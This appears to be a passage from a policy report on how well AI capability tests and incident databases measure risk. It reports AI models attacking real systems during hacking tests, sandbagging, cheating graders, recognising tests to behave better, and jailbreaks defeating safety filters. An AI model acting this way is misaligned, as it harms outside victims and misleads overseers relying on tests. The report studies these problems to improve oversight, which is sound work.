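All the federal measures came before any known AI catastrophe, but at least eight months after the first break-in by an Anthropic model, in January. Officials could not have responded to incidents that nobody had discovered, but they could have required earlier that hacking tests be isolated and monitored, since a model that is good at hacking is plainly dangerous if it escapes its test environment. Anthropic wrote in July that careful checks of internet access and live monitoring could have prevented its incidents or made them less likely.

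The task force can revise or drop its demands quickly, and reports of near misses would give it evidence for revising them. The accord depends on the companies' continued goodwill, and the October statement depends on the administration's continued interest. The 120-day review is a natural time for officials to define an incident, set a deadline and decide what happens to a company that misses it, but only Congress can make those decisions outlast the administration.

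## How well tests and incident records measure risk

The break-ins of 2026 revealed weaknesses in both tests and incident records. The tests themselves created some of the danger they were meant to measure, and the first victims Anthropic contacted had not noticed anything to report. Researchers have measured some of the errors in both kinds of evidence, though not equally well.

### How testers get from a threat to a decision

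A dangerous-capability evaluation measures whether a model can do something harmful, even if it would normally refuse. For example, Anthropic's May 2025 system card for Claude Opus 4 describes a test of whether the model could help someone with basic scientific training obtain a biological weapon. Anthropic could not let volunteers make a weapon, so it gave them up to two days to write a plan for acquiring one. A control group had only the internet. Another group also had a version of Opus 4 without safeguards, because refusals reveal little about what a model can do.

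The control group's plans scored 25% on average, and the Opus 4 group's scored 63%, about 2.5 times as much. Anthropic had calculated that a ratio of up to 2.8 would keep the risk acceptable, while a ratio of 5 or more would add significant risk. Opus 4's ratio was just below 2.8, but the company still applied stronger safeguards because it could not rule out that the model was dangerous.

That caution was sensible because each average had a margin of 13 points, so the ratio could have been as low as 1.3 (50 ÷ 38) or as high as 6.3 (76 ÷ 12). The trial was too small to show whether the model was above or below either threshold. It also measured the quality of a written plan, and much of the difficulty of making a pathogen may lie in laboratory skills that people can't learn from a plan.

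A safeguard evaluation measures how hard it is to get dangerous help from the version of a model that people use. In *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), Sharma, Tong and colleagues at Anthropic tested filters meant to stop universal jailbreaks. They gave outside testers ten forbidden questions and offered up to $15,000 for a single technique that got detailed answers to all of them. About 180 people spent more than 3,000 hours trying, and none succeeded.

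However, those filters also blocked too many harmless requests to be practical. Anthropic revised them and held a public contest in February 2025 with eight questions. Within about a week, four of the 339 participants had got through all eight, one of them with a universal jailbreak. When testers find no jailbreak, that result applies only to the version they attacked, and it depends on how many people tried and for how long.

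The effort a jailbreak takes is more informative than whether anyone found one. UK AISI reported in December 2025 that it had found universal jailbreaks for every system it had tested, but the time its experts needed to find one rose from about 10 minutes to more than seven hours between two models released six months apart.

Showing that a failure is rare takes many test runs. If a model fails in a share p of runs, the chance that N runs are all clean, meaning free of failures, is (1 − p)ᴺ, which falls to 5% when N is about 3 ÷ p. Anthropic's first search found a break-in in about one of every 23,500 test runs. To show with 95% confidence that a new model fails less often than that, a company would need about 70,000 clean runs under equally realistic conditions.

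### Abilities that testers fail to draw out

Testers can easily underestimate a model, because its score shows only what it did with the instructions, tools and time they gave it. Before Anthropic released Mythos 5 in June 2026, METR (2026) ran the model on 38 of METR's hardest software tasks to quickly find an upper limit on the model's abilities. Mythos 5 completed some tasks that every public model METR had evaluated had failed, and METR could not establish a limit without developing more hard tasks.

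METR still thought that Mythos 5 probably could not fully and reliably automate research projects lasting several weeks. It had seen the model misread subtle instructions and choose poor measures of success on an open-ended research task. It also relied on trends in earlier models and a little information from Anthropic. The conclusion may well be right, but it is closer to a forecast than a measurement.

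A model might also underperform on purpose, which researchers call sandbagging. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black et al., 2025) describes an experiment in which one team trained some models to hide their abilities and another team tried to identify them. The second team could not do so reliably, partly because the models imitated weaker ones convincingly. Training a model on one correct answer brought out hidden abilities, but it sometimes also improved models that had not been trained to hide their abilities, so an improvement did not prove that a model was sandbagging. The sandbagging models hid their abilities only because researchers had trained them to, so the experiment does not measure how common sandbagging is.

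Tests can also overestimate a model's abilities, because a model that exploits a mistake in the scoring program can get credit for a task it can't do. When METR tested OpenAI's GPT-5 in 2025, it used AI to review the model's written reasoning. According to METR's *Progress Report* (2025), the review suggested that GPT-5 was unlikely to be sandbagging but found many cases of cheating. METR also gained confidence from OpenAI's answers to a checklist of things that could make the results misleading. This method works only if the developer answers honestly and knows its own model well.

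### Evaluation awareness

In *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated* (2025), Needham, Edkins and colleagues gave models 1,000 prompts and transcripts, some from tests and some from real use, and measured how often a model rated a random test as more test-like than a random real conversation. Guessing would give 50%. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro reached 83%, and humans reached 92%. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* finds that the ability to distinguish tests from real use has become more common in models, so testers could miss dangerous capabilities before release.

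Schoen, Nitishinskaya and colleagues found evidence that recognising a test changes how a model behaves. In *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training* (2025), a study by OpenAI and the testing organisation Apollo Research, they trained OpenAI's o3 to reason about rules against deception before acting. Its rate of covert misbehaviour in tests fell from 13% to 0.4%, but the trained model also mentioned more often that it might be in a test. When the researchers removed such thoughts from its reasoning, it misbehaved more, so part of the improvement may have come from recognising the tests.

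Tests can understate how often an AI model misbehaves if the model recognises that it is being tested. Suppose a model recognises a share a of its tests and always behaves well in them, but otherwise misbehaves at rate r. Testers will see misbehaviour at a rate of (1 − a)r. If the model recognises 80% of its tests and testers see misbehaviour in 1% of all tests, the rate in real use is 5% (0.01 ÷ 0.2).

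It is hard to measure how often a model recognises a test and how this affects its behaviour. Anthropic's system card for Claude Sonnet 4.5 (2025) reported that the model said it was in a test in about 13% of the transcripts from one automated audit, but a model can recognise a test without mentioning it. Anthropic therefore also suppressed internal patterns associated with recognising tests, and found that the model sometimes behaved worse. Researchers can do this only with access to a model's internal workings, which most outside testers lack.

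Evaluation awareness can make a model look either more dangerous or safer than it is. A model that thinks its target is fake may be more willing to attack it, as the break-ins suggest. When UK AISI replayed its own incident, newer Claude models attacked less often but said more often that they were being tested, so the replay may have made them look safer than they are.

### Hazards nobody tests for, and changes after release

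In *Bench-2-CoP* (2025), Prandi, Suriani and colleagues compared nearly 195,000 questions from public benchmarks with the abilities and tendencies that the EU's code of practice tells companies to consider. The questions were heavily concentrated on a few problems, such as made-up facts, and none covered evading human oversight, self-replication or autonomous AI development. The leading companies' own evaluations cover some of these abilities, but smaller developers and outside researchers often rely on public benchmarks.

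Companies' policies have gaps too. Mengesha points out that they lack triggers for psychological harm that emerges in vulnerable people after long use, or for a model that copies itself out of its developer's control but then fails to improve itself. An update that made GPT-4o flatter users passed OpenAI's checks because none of them measured flattery.

Even a thorough test can become outdated when people change the model or give it new tools. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues studied both kinds of change in *Deep Ignorance* (2025). They trained models on data filtered to remove material relevant to biological weapons. The models resisted attempts to restore this knowledge with up to 300 million tokens (word fragments) of relevant text, more than ten times better than models with earlier safeguards. But they could still use dangerous information supplied to them, for example through a search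 tool. A test of the models alone would therefore not have shown what they could do with that tool.

METR has started to assess whole companies as well as single models. Its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) describes a pilot study of the risks from AI agents that Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI were using internally. METR (2026) considers periodic studies of this kind much more promising for assessing misalignment than judging one model when it goes on sale. A misaligned model, one with goals or habits its developer did not intend, could do damage inside the company before its public release. The company can also give an existing model new permissions without releasing anything.

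### Comparing test results with later harm

Regulators can check a drug trial's results against what later happens to patients. To check AI tests the same way, researchers would need to record each model's scores before release and then measure the harm it causes per million hours of use. Even then, the comparison could mislead, because companies respond to the scores. If they put the strongest safeguards on the models with the most alarming results, those models might cause the least harm, and the tests would look useless even if they had measured the risk correctly.

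The break-ins allow a rough check of Anthropic's tests. The company attributed the break-ins partly to two faults in its models, motivated reasoning and a willingness to do harm in pursuit of a narrow task, and said it had described both in earlier system cards. If so, its tests had found the right kind of behaviour. But those findings did not lead the company to ensure that its hacking tests were offline, and a company looking back can easily find an old warning that fits.

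The tests were also a poor guide to how often the behaviour would occur. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions affecting real people and organisations in nine of UK AISI's 43 runs, or 21%. With so few runs, the underlying rate could be anywhere from about 11% to 35%, but even 11% is more than 2,000 times the rate in Anthropic's first search. A failure rate means little unless the runs gave the model a real chance to fail, and the two figures are not directly comparable. UK AISI had deliberately given the model internet access, whereas Anthropic's total covers several models and runs in which internet access was only a possibility.

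### METR's review of Anthropic's risk report

Companies base their conclusions about catastrophic risk on more than one test. Anthropic's August 2026 *Risk Report* combines many kinds of evidence to assess misalignment, mainly in Mythos 5 and a model it calls "Model 2". It argues that the models are unlikely to have strong "covert capabilities", roughly the ability to do harm unnoticed, and that severe misalignment throughout a model's behaviour is very unlikely to have escaped notice. It also argues that safeguards are somewhat likely to prevent a catastrophe even if such misalignment exists.

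Anthropic bases its argument about undetected misalignment on experience with earlier models, experiments with training designed to go wrong, knowledge of its own training methods, and direct tests of behaviour. It acknowledges that evaluation awareness may be more common than it believes, and that models' abilities and tendencies might change suddenly as the models get larger.

Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) assessed this argument for METR in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. They worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report, so they checked the company's reasoning but did not test its models. Anthropic had the right to veto or redact their review but made no redactions, and its comments did not change their conclusions.

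The best guess of Jurkovic and colleagues was that the risk of catastrophe from misalignment was low as of July 2026, as Anthropic said. But they thought so mainly because the models were not capable enough to cause one, not because they trusted the alignment training or the safeguards. They called Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. After seeing examples that Anthropic left out of the public version, they also thought the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

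It matters why the risk is low, because some reasons will last longer than others. A simplified version of the calculation is:

risk = (chance of severe misalignment) × (chance the model could cause a catastrophe) × (chance safeguards fail)

With illustrative values of 10%, 1% and 50%, the risk is 0.05%. If a more capable model raises the 1% to 50%, the risk becomes 2.5%, fifty times as high, even if alignment and safeguards stay the same. METR's conclusion therefore needs to be rechecked for each more capable model, and METR could not use its June tests to put an upper limit on what Mythos 5 could do.

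METR reached a similarly mixed conclusion about the danger that AI could automate AI research. In May, METR (2026) found that the section on this danger in Anthropic's February report did not adequately support its conclusion. METR got much more access for the August report. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the mid-July models posed a low risk of catastrophe, but found it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold.

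Outsiders can't easily settle that disagreement. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) explains that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, to keep it from competitors. Much of that evidence had several plausible interpretations. The first review was easier to check but relied on the company's own account, while the second had better evidence that readers mostly can't see. A regulator with the right to inspect confidential evidence could use the better evidence and also check it.

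### How incident databases collect cases

The AI Incident Database accepts reports from the public and groups those about the same event into one incident. In October 2025 it contained 1,200 incidents and 5,300 reports. According to Sidhu and colleagues, it encourages volunteers with a leaderboard of top submitters. The OECD's AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor draws its cases from reputable news sources. Both therefore depend heavily on what journalists choose to cover.

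Abraham, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens*, distinguish three influences on the number of reports. In simple form:

reported incidents = amount of use × harm per use × share of harm that people report

If the number of recorded incidents doubles, AI may have become twice as dangerous, people may be using it twice as much, or journalists may be covering incidents twice as much. The databases cannot show which explanation is right because they do not record how much people use each system, a figure epidemiologists call the denominator.

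Reporters also favour unusual stories with clear victims or striking pictures. Self-driving car incidents in the database average 7.5 reports each (565 reports on 75 incidents), twice the average of 3.8 for deepfake incidents (1,114 reports on 296 incidents), perhaps because a crash has a known place and a company to blame. Claude's false murder tip made news as far away as Singapore, although it did little damage. Near misses usually stay out of the news because nobody outside the company hears about them. Sidhu and colleagues found no widely used system for collecting near misses in AI, whereas other high-risk industries treat them as a normal part of monitoring.

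There is also no agreed way to decide where one incident ends and another begins. Grok's fake images of undressed strangers could count as one incident or as millions. The database offers several systems for classifying incidents, but nobody has applied any of them to every case, which makes it harder to compare how often different harms occur.

News stories based on the database can exaggerate what it shows. In early 2026 a blog post on the database's website called deepfake fraud "a default business model". Abraham and colleagues report that four days later a Guardian headline described the post as a "study" that had found fraud "on an industrial scale". The database is a collection of news stories, so it cannot establish whether that claim is true.

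Companies can see far more incidents than journalists can, but they miss some too. Sidhu and colleagues cite an analysis of cloud services for generative AI in which people, rather than automated monitors, reported 38.3% of incidents. More sensitive monitors would catch more of these but also produce more false alarms for staff to check. Monitors may never detect harm that builds up slowly in a user's life, since most of it happens outside the conversation.

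### Checking the database against compulsory reports

Researchers have a rare chance to measure these biases in California, where companies that test self-driving cars must report every collision within ten days and their mileage each year. Abraham and colleagues compared these collision reports with the incident database from January 2019 to February 2025. The state recorded up to 22 collisions a month, while the database never recorded more than four incidents in a month.

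The monthly totals had a correlation of 0.123, so variation in one accounted for only about 1.5% of the variation in the other (0.123²). Abraham and colleagues then sorted each month into one of six phases, adapted from those that health agencies use for epidemics. The phases run from "no evidenced occurrence" through rapid growth to a harm that has become rare because safeguards work. The two sources put a month in the same phase 15.3% of the time, when chance alone would give 9.7%. Cohen's kappa, a measure of agreement, was:

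κ = (0.153 − 0.097) ÷ (1 − 0.097) ≈ 0.062

A value of 0 means agreement no better than chance, and 1 means perfect agreement. The paper describes the comparison as covering 85 months, but the dates span only 74, so the exact figures are worth treating with some caution.

The result shows that news-based counts are a poor guide to how often self-driving cars collide, but the database can still be useful. The state requires reports of minor bumps, which journalists reasonably ignore. A database that included every fatal crash but no minor bumps would also correlate poorly with the state's totals, yet it might be better for deciding which companies to investigate.

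Adjusting for the distance driven also changed the apparent trend. The number of incidents in the database stayed roughly level from December 2020 to November 2024, while the number per million miles appeared to fall. The fall was not statistically significant (p = 0.27), so the cars may not have become safer, but someone looking only at the raw count would have had no reason to check whether they had.

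Abraham and colleagues conclude that governments should not use automatic triggers based on these counts. They propose that experts combine the reports with their knowledge of an industry and announce which phase a hazard has reached. To demonstrate this, they removed incidents involving Teslas, because a human was supervising those cars, and read the remaining reports for signs of major changes. They identified Waymo's first Californian incident in 2016, Cruise's expansion in 2022 and its withdrawal after a crash in October 2023.

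These moments were important, but people who already know an industry's history can easily find them. A fairer test would give experts only the reports available on a past date, then compare their judgment with the state's figures.

No official count of deepfakes exists to compare with reported incidents. Abraham and colleagues estimated access to deepfake tools from how many users had bookmarked eight projects on GitHub, a website for sharing software, and adjusted for public interest using Google searches. They found a lasting rise in reported incidents from March 2022, about a year before the raw numbers surged. They connected the rise to two face-swapping tools, Roop and FaceFusion, but both came out in 2023, which fits the later surge better. GitHub bookmarks are also a weak measure of use, because most visitors to an undressing website never look at the software behind it.

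### Which evidence suits which hazard

| Kind of hazard | What tests can show | What incident records can show |
|---|---|---|
| Frequent and visible, such as collisions or sexual deepfakes | Whether a product fails, often after a few dozen attempts | How often harm occurs and whether a rule reduces it, if the amount of use is known |
| Slow and diffuse, such as emotional dependence on a chatbot | How a model behaves in long conversations | Severe individual cases, but rarely the share of harm that AI caused |
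| Rare and catastrophic, such as an AI-assisted epidemic | Whether a model has a dangerous ability and how hard its safeguards are to defeat | Near misses, if someone looks for them and reports them |

Incident records are most useful for frequent, visible harms. Regulators can require companies to report both the harm and the amount of use, as California does for self-driving cars. They can then see within a year or two whether a rule is working. Tests are still worthwhile because they can catch a problem before anyone is harmed, as a tester could have done with Grok.

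Tests and incident records both measure slow, diffuse harm poorly. A tester can simulate a weeks-long conversation but not its effect on a lonely teenager, and an incident report can describe a death without showing what caused it. A company could learn more by giving a new safeguard to a random half of its users and comparing signs of distress between the two groups. With hundreds of millions of users, it could detect differences too small to show up in national statistics. The comparison would cover only signs the company can see, and people who feel worse may stop using the product.

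Governments have to rely mainly on tests to assess the risk of rare catastrophes, because an adequate incident record would exist only after such catastrophes had happened. A capability test can show that a model would help someone make a pathogen, but it does not measure how many people want to make one, so it cannot establish how probable a catastrophe is.

Uncertain tests can also make cooperation harder. Mengesha cites experiments in which players contribute money to avoid a shared disaster. Players who don't know how much money is needed contribute far less, even if they want to cooperate. AI companies may likewise hesitate to pay for safeguards if they don't know which level of ability is dangerous and doubt that their competitors will pay. Publishing the uncertainty in test results is still right, but that uncertainty strengthens the case for a rule that applies to every company.

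### How tests and incidents can correct each other

Test records can improve incident records, as the break-ins show. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), test records revealed the incidents, but the first search was quick and relied on an AI agent, which missed the fourth case, from January.

The company's later search of 481 million transcripts had two stages. The first looked for signs of internet access, such as web addresses, and selected 9.2 million transcripts. Claude reviewed those in the second stage and found the same four incidents. Finding all the known cases is reassuring, but four is a small number. A search that missed half of all such incidents would still have a 6% chance of finding all four (0.5⁴).

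Those incidents also improved later tests. Anthropic built a new evaluation based on them, and UK AISI stopped providing internet access by default in its hacking tests. Developers now know to check whether a model will attack a target that might be real, a situation few test designers would have created on purpose.

Tests can improve incident records by showing investigators what to search for. Anthropic's system cards had described models doing harm in pursuit of a narrow task, but the company did not find the January break-in until August. If each worrying test result had led to a search of past records, the company might have found the break-in months earlier.

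Comparing two separate incident records can also help estimate how many incidents both miss. Suppose companies report 60 incidents of some kind, journalists report 40, and 12 appear on both lists. The journalists found 20% of the companies' incidents (12 ÷ 60). If they found the same share of all incidents, there were about 200 in total (40 ÷ 0.2), of which 112 are on neither list. Epidemiologists use this method, called capture–recapture, to estimate undetected cases of disease. For AI, it would probably underestimate the total, because serious incidents are more likely to appear on both lists. Officials would also need to match individual cases, which they could not do under laws that have companies or governments publish only yearly totals.
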